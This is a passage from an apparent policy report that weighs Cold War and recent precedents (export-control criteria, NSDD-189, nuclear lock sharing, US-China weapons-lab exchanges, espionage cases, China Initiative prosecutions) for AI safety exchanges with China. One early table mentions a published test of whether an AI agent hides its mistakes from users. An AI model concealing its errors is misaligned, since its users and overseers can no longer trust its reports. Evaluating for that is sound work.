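The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of its criteria, and it thought very little research would. For "gray area" research that met all four but did not justify classification, the panel proposed letting the government bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on projects it funded. It also proposed that an agency could have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, while the university kept the right to publish.

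The table below applies the panel's criteria to two AI examples, with China in place of the Soviet Union. The panel did not consider AI, so the judgements in the table are not its own. One example is a published test of whether an AI agent hides its mistakes from users. The other is the unpublished data filter from the Singapore workshop example, which also makes the model better at programming.

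| The panel's criterion | Published test | Unpublished filter |
|---|---|---|
| The field is moving fast, and basic science soon finds practical uses | Met | Met |
| It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques | Probably not met | Met |
| Its transfer would give the rival a significant military benefit in the near term | Not met | Uncertain |
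| The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls | Not met | Uncertain |

Both examples easily meet the first criterion, because a company can use a new AI method in its next training run.

On the second point, the filter is a production technique, and both armed forces and businesses want better programming. The published test measures a finished model and has no obvious military use. Some other tests would come closer to having one. RAND points out that developers could use a test of a model's cyberattack skills to train the model to improve them.

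The third criterion is military benefit, so harm to an American company's sales would not be enough. China can already download a published test, so handing one over gives it nothing new. The filter might improve Chinese military software, but only if a Chinese developer can make it work and the armed forces then use the resulting model. Whether the filter meets this criterion therefore depends on how quickly one expects armed forces to benefit from gains in general AI ability.

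The published test fails the fourth criterion because anyone can read it. The filter meets that criterion only if no laboratory in China, or in a country with weaker controls, has found the same thing, and the American company may be unable to tell whether one has.

The panel would therefore not have restricted the test. The filter is a plausible candidate for control, but the decision depends on how far Chinese laboratories have progressed, which a safety exchange might help Americans find out. The filter's owner does not need to settle that question, because the panel wrote its criteria to limit what the government could impose on universities, and a company can keep its methods secret for any reason.

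The panel also looked briefly at China, whose industry the United States was helping to modernise in 1982. It pointed out that the restrictions on Chinese students did not reflect this policy. It reprinted a State Department letter of September 1981 to a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota. Officials had reviewed the programme of a visiting Chinese scholar, Qi Yulu, because they were concerned about the transfer of classified or export-controlled technology.

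### NSDD-189 and open research

The Reagan administration adopted a simpler rule than the panel's. Its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community." The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results companies and governments normally restrict.

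The policy is to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the funding agency must classify it, and must decide whether to do so before awarding the money. Researchers benefit from knowing at the start whether they will be able to publish. The policy omits the panel's middle category of limited restrictions on unclassified work.

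The directive makes an exception for restrictions imposed by American statutes, which leaves room for export-control law. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued that the directive and a memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers contained a loophole that could let the administration reassert control.

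NSDD-189 still appears to be in force. The government reaffirmed it in 2001 and 2010, according to JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019). Stanford University's guidance for its researchers, *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025), still relies on the directive's definition of fundamental research.

The National Science Foundation asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the American government, whether openness was still wise given China's behaviour, and gave it access to classified and public evidence. JASON found real problems, including undisclosed commitments to Chinese institutions and collaborations in which the Chinese side did not reciprocate. But it also found that the scale of the problem was still "poorly defined", 37 years after the Corson panel made much the same complaint. FAS reported that some of what officials had interpreted as theft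 looked to JASON like ordinary scientific sharing.

JASON mainly recommended disclosure, with universities and the foundation treating a failure to declare foreign commitments much as they treat scientific misconduct. It advised against closing off whole fields of fundamental research. *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls* (Taylor, 2024) reports that in a second study in 2024, JASON again opposed broad controls and proposed assessing risks project by project.

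Recent policy has moved towards controlling people and partners. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) praises an open research environment but plans to deny fundamental-research funding to high-risk organisations, including companies on an official list of Chinese military companies, and to vet some proposals automatically. In the same month, the Pentagon told 30 universities to audit research partners it had flagged as security threats (Bennet, *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities*, 2026). A university can therefore be free to publish a result and still get into trouble over its research partners.

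Defenders of AI safety exchanges can cite NSDD-189 to support openly published university research, but not a company's unpublished training methods. Those methods are proprietary, so they fall outside the directive's definition of fundamental research.

### Permissive action links

The Corson panel dealt with technology that the United States wanted to keep from the Soviet Union, but the United States wanted the Soviets to have permissive action links. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, for example by requiring a code.

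In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for the coded locks on its nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet detonation could have started a war, so Americans were safer if Soviet commanders had better control of their weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the sharing was possible because both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An engineer can describe a switch that stays open until someone enters the right code without saying how the warhead behind it works. A lock built deep into the warhead would be harder to explain safely.

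Sharing with China and Pakistan went less well. RAND attributes this to a lack of earlier contact between experts, which impeded cooperation even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American policymakers also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness for launch if it had more confidence in their locks, and that this would raise the overall risk.

It is less certain how much earlier contact mattered in the Soviet case. RAND considers it an important reason for the success, but *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) finds that the early sharing needed little of it. Ding's view fits the first locks better because they were simple, and a government can share a basic design even if its engineers do not know the other side's well. Contact probably matters more when a device is complicated and the recipient needs help to make it work. American nuclear scientists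 did visit Chinese laboratories, so a complete absence of contact cannot explain the Chinese case.

The precedent shows that a government can make itself safer by giving safety technology to a rival, if it can explain the safety device separately from the weapon. It is weaker evidence that AI workshops are safe, because the United States decided in advance what to tell the Soviet Union, while critics of AI exchanges mostly fear what a participant might reveal by accident.

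The comparison with AI also fails because the technologies differ. Some methods for making an AI system safer also make it more capable, whereas a lock on a nuclear warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. The American government controlled the designs of its locks, while private companies own many of the most valuable AI methods and have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

The objection about Pakistan also applies to AI. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which might encourage Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". If a shared method made a Chinese system somewhat more reliable, China's armed forces might start using the system before it was reliable enough, and an error could set off a crisis. A procedure for reporting accidents could have some of the same effect, but it resembles the early locks much more than a training method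 does, because an engineer can explain it without describing how her company builds its models.

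## American nuclear scientists' visits to China

Nuclear weapons scientists from the United States and China started visiting each other around 1979, when their governments established full diplomatic relations. These visits are the closest precedent for AI safety exchanges, because scientists who knew valuable secrets met counterparts from a rival country, partly to discuss safety and arms control. Most of the contacts stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

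### Visits to Los Alamos and Lop Nur

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces many of the early contacts to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai. From 1986 to 1997, Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. He saw much of what he describes, but he was also one of the exchanges' main supporters.

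Yang came to Los Alamos in 1978 with a delegation of Chinese scientists and gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people, even in China, knew that he had ties to the nuclear weapons programme. He later invited Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director who had moved to a private company. Agnew visited Fudan in 1980 and agreed to return only if he could see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He went there in 1982 and, according to Hecker, was the first Westerner to do so.

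Both sides wanted information from the visit. Agnew's hosts asked him many questions about Los Alamos and American weapons, and he said he told them very little. He walked through the test tunnels and, with permission, took home pieces of drilled rock for Los Alamos to analyse. The type of rock affects how strongly an underground explosion shakes the ground, so the samples could help Americans estimate the size of Chinese tests from distant seismic readings. He also brought back a Chinese request for permissive action links, which the Department of Energy refused.

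In June 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Two of them, John and Adele Hopkins, were Los Alamos weapons scientists. The others, including Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, knew about nuclear weapons but worked in foreign intelligence analysis. According to Hecker, the Chinese hosts knew about their intelligence work and still gave the group extraordinary access. American intelligence therefore also used scientific visits, in this case with little attempt to hide its involvement.

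### The laboratory-to-laboratory programme

Hecker first went to China in March 1994. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left its nuclear material in danger of theft, and he wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. At a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing, he found security lax or non-existent. In October he and four colleagues went to Sichuan to visit the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons.

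He hoped for broad cooperation in basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust. But many in Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department allowed only a narrow programme on arms control and the protection of nuclear material. In January 1995 the directors of three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, proposed it to the academy, which accepted.

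Prindle, who managed Sandia's China projects, explained in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that government officials supervised the exchanges closely but did not take part in them. Each country paid its own costs. The programme was small, and at its peak the American side funded the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory.

Most of the work concerned ways to guard and track nuclear material, monitor a ban on nuclear tests and control nuclear exports. Eighteen of the academy's scientists traveled 28 hours to Beijing for a workshop on export controls in August 1997. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material, with sensors, alarms and accounting software, and published a bilingual guide to the subject.

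China also refused some proposals. The Americans suggested jointly analysing the seismic signals from mining blasts, which would have made it easier to tell them from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would help Americans work out the size of its past tests. Agnew had carried rock home from Lop Nur for a related purpose about 15 years earlier.

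*The Cox Committee Report*, a critique published by Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), describes the American security rules. An interagency group that included the State, Energy and Defense departments approved each subject in advance. Chinese visitors could not enter areas where classified work took place, except for the director's office on courtesy visits. At Livermore, counterintelligence staff checked the visitors' backgrounds, taught American participants to recognise elicitation, and questioned travellers when they came home. Delegations to China travelled as a group, booked their own hotels and brought their own interpreters, and even members who knew Chinese spoke English.

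An AI company could adopt most of these rules for a workshop abroad. However, the American organisers recognised from the start that the academy could use the programme to pick out experts worth targeting, and the rules would not remove that risk.

Marco Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on the programme, said that none of its discussions came close to helping China build weapons. He handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, so he was defending work he had taken part in. But he and his co-authors pointed out that the programme's congressional critics had published no evidence of a leak from it.

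### Peter Lee's disclosures

The clearest known loss of secrets happened on trips outside the programme. Peter Lee, a Taiwan-born American physicist at Los Alamos, travelled to China in December 1984. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Investigation of Peter Lee* (2001), he met Chen Nengkuan, a scientist from the weapons academy, in a Beijing hotel room on 9 January 1985. Chen told him that the questions were classified and that he could answer by nodding or shaking his head. Chen then drew a hohlraum, a device that scientists use with lasers to create a tiny nuclear detonation they can study when designing weapons. Lee answered the questions although he knew that the answers were secret.

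The next day Lee spent two hours answering questions from a group of the academy's scientists. He drew diagrams of several hohlraums, described problems in the American testing programme and discussed part of a classified paper he had written in 1982.

A scientist can reveal a great deal with a nod if the person asking already knows the possible answers. In the earlier example, the rival AI laboratory with ten candidate methods would need at most four yes-or-no answers to find the one that works, by asking each time whether it was in the first half of the remaining list.

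By 1997 Lee worked for TRW, a defence contractor. He told the company he was going to China on holiday at his own expense, but he went as a guest of the academy's institute in Beijing. In a lecture there on 11 May, he told nearly 30 leading scientists about an American and British project that studied whether radar could detect submerged submarines. When someone asked about detecting submarines, he showed an image of a ship's wake, drew a graph and pointed out where to filter the data to make a wake easier to find. His hosts kept the graphs and brought them to a second lecture in another city a few days later.

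Lee stated on a company form that no foreigner had asked him for technical information. After the FBI questioned him, he asked a Chinese official for false receipts showing that he had paid for the trip, and gave them to the agents. He confessed in October 1997 after failing a lie-detector test. On 8 December he pleaded guilty to attempting to pass on national defence information in 1985 and to making a false statement, which together carried a maximum of 15 years in prison. In March 1998 a judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house, three years' probation, 3,000 hours of community service and a $20,000 fine.

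American officials disagreed about how much harm he had done. Experts at the Department of Energy concluded that his 1985 disclosures gave China's nuclear weapons programme "significant material assistance". A Justice Department lawyer questioned their importance, because the government had declassified the information before it discovered the leak. The Senate inquiry replied that the 1982 paper remained secret until 1996, so China could have benefited from it for 11 years. The inquiry's argument is stronger, because the value of secret information depends largely on getting it early.

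The 1997 lectures caused a similar dispute. The Navy was reluctant to support a prosecution, and defence officials compiled a long list of public material on the subject. But Richard Twogood, the project's former technical leader, said Lee had revealed the heart of its most important achievement. Prosecutors did not charge Lee over the lectures. The Senate's account is contested, because Specter (2001), in *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, acknowledged that his subcommittee could not reach bipartisan agreement on a report. Seven prominent Chinese scientists wrote a letter calling Lee innocent, which the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Scientists Defend Southland Spy* described as an apparently government-orchestrated effort.

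The programme's rules did not cover either trip. In 1997 Lee hid his hosts' role from his employer, much as David Zheng kept his Nanjing lecture from GE. But the official contacts involved some of the same Chinese scientists. Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, was among those who questioned Lee in 1985. Yu visited Los Alamos in 1988, and he and Chen met Hecker's delegation in Beijing in 1994. Scientists who sincerely wanted to cooperate were evidently also willing to ask an American for secrets.

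### Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of the W-88, a compact warhead for American submarine missiles. The Energy Department's counterintelligence chief blamed espionage and lax security at the weapons laboratories. The FBI came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos, who had failed to report contacts with Chinese weapons scientists in Beijing. The New York Times published the suspicions on 6 March 1999 without naming him, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Lee.

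Prosecutors eventually brought 59 charges against Wen Ho Lee over his handling of nuclear weapons data, some of which he had copied onto portable tapes (Reno and Freeh, *Statement for the Record*, 2000). They did not charge him with passing any of it to China. They nonetheless persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail, arguing that his release would gravely threaten the nuclear balance. On 13 September 2000, after about nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty to one count. The judge apologised to him and released him (Congressional Research Service, *China*, 2006).

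Hecker thinks the plea understated security violations that he calls egregious, but says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. The two cases show that a punishment can be a poor guide to the damage done. Peter Lee avoided prison after confessing that he had told secrets to Chinese weapons scientists. Wen Ho Lee spent most of a year in solitary confinement, although prosecutors never charged him with giving China anything.

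### The Cox report and the damage assessment

Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, chaired a House committee that began investigating in 1998 whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. The committee took up nuclear weapons only in its last two months. Its public report of 25 May 1999 concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads and had saved years of effort. The nuclear chapter, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design Information*, lists espionage, reading unclassified publications and "extensive interactions" with scientists from the weapons laboratories among the ways China collected information.

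The committee was more measured about the laboratory programme. It accepted that the official talks were supposed to cover only arms control and accounting for nuclear material, and it noted the Energy Department's view that they had produced some unique insights. It worried more about conversations outside the official meetings, which could help China target American scientists. It also complained that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims, and that the government had never definitively assessed the risks and benefits.

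Five weeks before the public report, the intelligence agencies released the main findings of their own study. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) attributes China's technical advances to espionage, contact with American and other foreign scientists, conferences and publications, unauthorised disclosures in the media, declassified American information, and China's own work. It adds that the "relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

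The agencies found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its weapons programme by helping it concentrate on promising designs. But they saw no sign that China had yet modernised its deployed nuclear forces as a result. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that experts did not know whether China had acquired secret documents or American scientists had let information slip at conferences.

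Neither critics nor defenders of exchanges can use this finding to show whether scientists' meetings caused a large or small loss. Contact with scientists is on the list, but nobody could measure its share.

The Stanford scholars argued that the Cox committee had given readers no way to judge how much China had stolen and how much it had learned from public sources or worked out itself. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, thought it extremely improbable that China could copy a warhead from partial information. He also doubted that China could field a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests, which it had stopped in 1996. This second argument now looks weaker. Hecker cites a 2025 history in which Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, found that China had used its tests between 1992 and 1996 to develop smaller, lighter warheads. China could have used any American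 secrets it had acquired by then in those tests.

Nicholas Rostow of Cox's office wrote a reply to Panofsky, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists among its sources on the dispute. The critics conceded that the classified version might contain some of the justification for the committee's conclusions. Although they could show that the published evidence was thin, they could not rule out better evidence that the committee was unable to publish.

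China formally ended the contacts. Its agencies began postponing or cancelling a series of activities in February 1999, and the government then cut off the American weapons laboratories for several years. By then, American officials and members of Congress were also strongly discouraging contact.

### Whether the exchange was a net loss

The American side learned a good deal. Hecker's team concluded in 1994 that China had probably not designed its warheads to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the explosive at a single point will not set off a significant nuclear explosion. Chinese scientists also said that their country would sign the test ban treaty after a few more tests, which was useful to know while the Clinton administration was trying to secure the treaty. China signed it in 1996. Prindle reported that the US embassy valued the 1997 export-control workshop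 as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

On 7 October 1994, during the week that Hecker's delegation spent at the academy's headquarters, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur. Hecker did not know about the test, even though the academy's director was hosting the Americans. According to Zhang, it demonstrated principles for an advanced warhead that would later help China put several warheads on one missile. Access to a rival's scientists can therefore lead visitors to overestimate how much they know.

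Hecker argues that the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research, because such knowledge lasts longer than a design secret. He offers this as an answer to the charge of theft, but it can also count against the exchanges, because knowing how to run a weapons laboratory may be more useful than a single blueprint. The academy later rebuilt itself along American lines. The visits were only one source of that knowledge, since China also recruited Western-trained scientists and descriptions of the American approach were widely published. Similarly, a visitor to an AI company might learn how it chooses its experiments, even if the agenda bans technical secrets.

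The programme of the 1990s was probably a net gain for the United States. It avoided weapons design, nobody has shown that it leaked anything, and it opened contacts that Americans found hard to replace. Ending it did not isolate the academy, which kept working with Russian weapons laboratories on science much closer to weapons. The looser visits of the 1980s are harder to judge. They gave Americans remarkable access, but Peter Lee was revealing secrets to some of the same Chinese scientists in those years, and other careless answers may have left no record.

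Classified evidence could change either judgement. The most detailed public accounts of the programme come from people who worked on it, and the committee that condemned it did not publish all its evidence. The CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), by the experts who reviewed the damage assessment, asked for a separate study of the contacts and warned against forgetting the value of these contacts because of concern for secrets. Hecker says the government ignored this advice.

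The disagreement later prevented the two sides from restarting the programme. The Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research wanted a letter from the Energy Department stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The American official who tried to arrange it in 2005 and 2006 told Hecker that he could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial".

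## The China Initiative prosecutions of academics

Between 2018 and 2022, American prosecutors charged academics under the China Initiative, a Department of Justice programme that Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced in November 2018. Unlike Peter Lee and Wen Ho Lee, who had access to weapons secrets, most of these academics did research that they meant to publish. In the best-known cases, prosecutors accused a scientist of hiding a Chinese job, contract or grant and did not allege that any secret had reached China.

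### From trade secrets to grant forms

The Department of Justice said the programme would find and prosecute people who stole trade secrets, hacked computers or committed economic espionage. The department also wanted the programme to protect American infrastructure from risky foreign investment and compromised supply chains.

The cases soon shifted towards what officials called research integrity. A typical defendant had applied for an American grant without mentioning a post or funding in China. Prosecutors treated this as a false statement, or as wire fraud, arguing in the latter case that the scientist had obtained the money by deceit. Many of the undisclosed ties were to the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state programme that paid scientists working abroad to bring their expertise to China. Joining such a programme is not in itself illegal, as NCSC acknowledges.

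In the Brennan Center's *The 'China Initiative' Failed U.S. Research and National Security* (2024), the former FBI agent Michael German blames the shift on a need for statistics. He says agents looked for people with a connection to China and then searched for a crime. Andrew Lelling, a former chief federal prosecutor in Boston, gave a more innocent reason, that espionage cases take longer to investigate. A prosecutor can build a disclosure case from a contract and a grant form, but proving espionage requires showing what information moved and for whom. Both explanations could be true, since prosecutors under pressure to produce cases would bring the quicker ones first.

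The department ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He defended the department's motives as "genuine national security concerns", but said that grouping cases under a China label had helped create a harmful perception of bias, and that scientists had described a chilling effect on research. From then on, his division would supervise the academic cases and weigh the evidence of intent, whether an omission mattered to an official decision, and the link to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an omission would be less likely to face prosecution.

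### How many cases involved espionage

The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case, so every count depends on which cases its compilers included. MIT Technology Review published the best-known count in 2021. Its reporters explained their method in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. They started from press releases on the department's web page, found the matching court records, and added cases that officials had acknowledged as part of the programme but had left off the page.

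The reporters found 77 cases. According to the Brennan Center, only 19, about a quarter, included a charge of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property, and about a third of the 77 had ended in a conviction. Of the people charged, 88% had Chinese ancestry. Soon after the reporters sent their questions, the Justice Department revised its China Initiative page, removing 17 cases and adding two by the reporters' count. A former official suggested that some entries, such as a turtle-smuggling ring, may have been listed by mistake.

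Bloomberg News examined the 50 indictments on the Justice Department's China Initiative page in late 2021 and found that 38% accused academics of fraud over undisclosed Chinese ties. About a fifth concerned economic espionage, and only three alleged that secrets had gone to Chinese agents. FPRI's *The China Initiative and Its Implications for American Universities* (2022) counted 19 university cases. Six defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted, while nine had been acquitted or had their charges dropped. This was a very poor record, since about 90% of federal defendants plead guilty.

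The low conviction rate across the whole programme is weaker evidence, because many cases were still open in 2021 and some defendants were in China, where American police could not arrest them. The department also caught real thieves. A University of Southern California list of prosecutions includes Xiaorong You, whom a jury convicted of economic espionage in April 2021, and an Ohio hospital researcher who received 33 months in prison for conspiring to steal trade secrets and sell them to China. Olsen also pointed to four recent espionage cases in which China targeted Americans connected to the intelligence community. The programme's record against academics was much worse than its record against spies and thieves, and academics are the better comparison for people who attend scientific exchanges.

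### Charles Lieber

Charles Lieber, a pioneer of nanoscience, chaired Harvard's chemistry department. From 2008 to 2019 his research group received more than $15 million from American agencies, including the Department of Defense. At the same time he had an arrangement with Wuhan University of Technology that he did not tell Harvard about. His Thousand Talents contract entitled him to up to $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 in living expenses and about $1.5 million for joint research in Wuhan.

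A jury convicted him in December 2021 of lying to federal authorities about these ties and failing to report the income. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody and two years of supervised release, including six months of home confinement. The judge also ordered him to pay a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution.

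In April 2025 Lieber took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's international graduate school in Shenzhen, which also gave him its highest faculty honour. The move is weak evidence of what he intended in 2012, because he made it after a conviction that had wrecked his career in the United States. Someone who already distrusted him could still take it as proof that he had always been loyal to China. China now has his full-time services openly and legally, and they are probably more valuable to it than the part-time arrangement he tried hard to hide.

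### Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a Chinese Canadian engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative. Prosecutors charged him in February 2020 with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. A 2011 law bars NASA from funding joint work with China, and prosecutors said Hu had obtained NASA money while hiding a joint appointment at a Chinese university, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021).

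None of the six counts alleged that Hu had passed anything to China. The FBI had kept him under surveillance for 21 months and found no evidence of espionage. An agent admitted during the first trial that he had used false information. The FBI had also tried to pressure Hu into spying on China for the United States, apparently because of the same Chinese connections that had made him a suspect.

The jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2021. The government wanted a second trial, but in September the judge acquitted Hu on every count, ruling that no rational jury could find that he had schemed to defraud NASA. His university, which had dismissed him, took him back in 2022.

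### Gang Chen

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese contracts, appointments and awards off his applications for Department of Energy grants. They did not allege that he had given China secret information.

Part of the case against Chen rested on a misunderstanding about $25 million that a Chinese university had agreed to provide over five years. MIT's president said the agreement was with MIT, not with Chen personally. MIT paid for Chen's defence, and 170 of its faculty members signed a letter supporting him.

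Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved* reports that prosecutors acknowledged in January 2022 that Chen had not been obliged to disclose the ties. A court dismissed the charges at their request, a year after they were filed. Of the four cases, Chen's is the most damaging to the disclosure argument, because it is not improper for a scientist to leave out ties that nobody requires him to report.

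### Feng Tao

The investigation of Feng Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, began after a dispute with a visiting scholar over the authorship of a paper. The scholar demanded $300,000 and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy", according to Colorado Lawyer's *United States v. Tao* (2024). Just Security's *Amid New Trial, End of Chinese Espionage "Initiative" Brings Little Relief* describes the resulting espionage allegations as admitted fabrications and says that investigators found no spying or theft of intellectual property.

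Tao had concealed a relationship with a Chinese university from the University of Kansas. He faced ten federal charges, all over concealment. A jury convicted him in 2022 of wire fraud and one false statement, but the trial judge threw out the wire-fraud verdicts because the government had not proved a scheme to take money or property from the university or the funding agencies. In 2023 the judge sentenced him to time served and two years of supervised release (The Lawrence Times, *Federal appellate court tosses final conviction*, 2024).

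The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, reversed the remaining conviction on 11 July 2024. Its majority accepted that Tao had hidden the relationship. But a false statement is a federal crime only if it could affect an official decision, and the government had too little evidence that this one could have affected any decision by the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation (NSF).

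### What a hidden tie can tell investigators

There is a case for disclosure rules even if they catch no spies. If a scientist works for two employers and tells only one, the other cannot judge whether his obligations conflict or whether he is selling the same research twice. NCSC is especially concerned about researchers who accept foreign government money for work that an American agency is also funding. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) goes further and lists "technology transfer disguised as collaboration" as part of China's espionage, alongside hacking and theft by insiders. An intelligence service could also pressure a scientist by threatening to reveal a hidden contract.

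The espionage cases lend the argument some support, since David Zheng and Peter Lee both hid from their employers who had invited them to China. But this does not show that most people who hide a tie are passing secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 American scientists have ties to China, that 100 of them leave a tie off a form, and that two of those 100 pass on secrets while nobody else does. A scientist who hid a tie would then have a 2% chance of being a leaker, ten times the 0.2% average for the whole group. A counterintelligence officer would be right to look at those 100 first, but a prosecutor who treated each of them as a probable spy would be wrong about 98.

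Critics are right that the prosecutions reveal little about intelligence collection, and the cases don't show that scientific exchanges leak secrets. Prosecutors can bring a disclosure case without finding out what a scientist told his Chinese colleagues, so the absence of espionage charges doesn't prove that he shared no secrets. That absence is stronger evidence in the cases of Hu and Tao, because investigators there began by looking for spying. In Lieber's case, the public record shows what Wuhan offered to pay but not what unpublished work, if any, it received.

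Agencies can also enforce disclosure without putting scientists on trial. In 2024 three American universities paid more than $700,000, $500,000 and more than $300,000 to settle claims that they had failed to disclose foreign support for researchers with federal grants. The $500,000 case involved a scientist who had money from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and was seeking an NSF grant. These penalties fall on institutions with lawyers and compliance staff, and they don't require anyone to suggest that a professor is a spy.

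### Scientists who left or stopped applying

*Caught in the crossfire*, published in *PNAS* in 2023, is the best-known study of the programme's effect on scientists. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

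The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, according to *Ending the China Initiative adds to the growing skepticism*, an article in the conservative outlet Campus Reform that criticised the decision to end the programme. Respondents therefore answered shortly after Hu's acquittal and around the time prosecutors dropped the Chen case, when fear was probably near its peak. Frightened scientists may also have been more likely to take part, and those who had thought about leaving would not necessarily leave. Without a similar survey from before 2018, it is hard to say how much of the fear the programme caused.

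Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on scientific papers to track researchers' moves, and found a steady rise in the number of scientists of Chinese descent moving from the United States to China. The Brennan Center cites a 2024 study which found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that most of those who left returned to China. The programme overlapped with the pandemic, tighter visa rules and generous Chinese job offers, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to the prosecutions, but the survey makes it likely that they account for some of it.

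Other losses do not appear in migration data. Chen moved to research topics with less obvious commercial uses and avoided contact with researchers and students from China. Hu stopped taking Chinese students and struggled to get funding. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, ran its own investigations of undisclosed ties, and these ended careers without a trial.

AI is more exposed to this sort of loss than most fields. By Ro Khanna's figure, more than a third of the country's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, so even a small increase in departures would mean losing many skilled people. Neither migration study looks at AI researchers separately, and they may behave differently because American companies pay them so well. But a researcher who moves to a Chinese laboratory brings years of practical know-how, including a sense of which approaches have failed,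 and can keep answering questions while working there.

A rough calculation shows how a security measure could give rivals more than it keeps from them. Suppose two researchers a year leave an American company for Chinese rivals, and each saves a rival one month. If a crackdown increased departures by 75%, to an average of 3.5 a year, the rivals would gain an extra 1.5 months a year. In the earlier examples, a workshop on risk management gave away an expected 0.03 months and a technical collaboration 0.54. The crackdown would have to prevent 50 such workshops, or about three such collaborations, every year to offset that gain. All the inputs are invented, and a less frightening crackdown would drive away fewer researchers. Still, critics of exchanges seldom include departures in their estimates.

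### Research-security rules in 2025 and 2026

In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have revived the China Initiative as the "CCP Initiative", but lawmakers dropped a later attempt in January 2026. Individual arrests have continued, including those of several Chinese researchers accused of smuggling biological samples or concealing ties to state institutions. Funding rules have changed more, and increasingly forbid ties that scientists previously only had to declare.

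Since mid-2025, lead researchers on recent NSF awards have had to certify every year that they are not taking part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*. A contract like Lieber's would now probably disqualify a scientist from an NSF award even if he declared it.

On 8 July 2026 NSF announced a much broader ban. Under it, NSF money may not support research in collaboration with organisations on any of 12 government restricted lists, or with their employees. Senior researchers on an award may not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept research funding from one. The law firm Steptoe says in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that applicants will have to certify compliance and that a reckless false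 certification could bring heavy penalties. NSF planned to introduce the ban during the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026.

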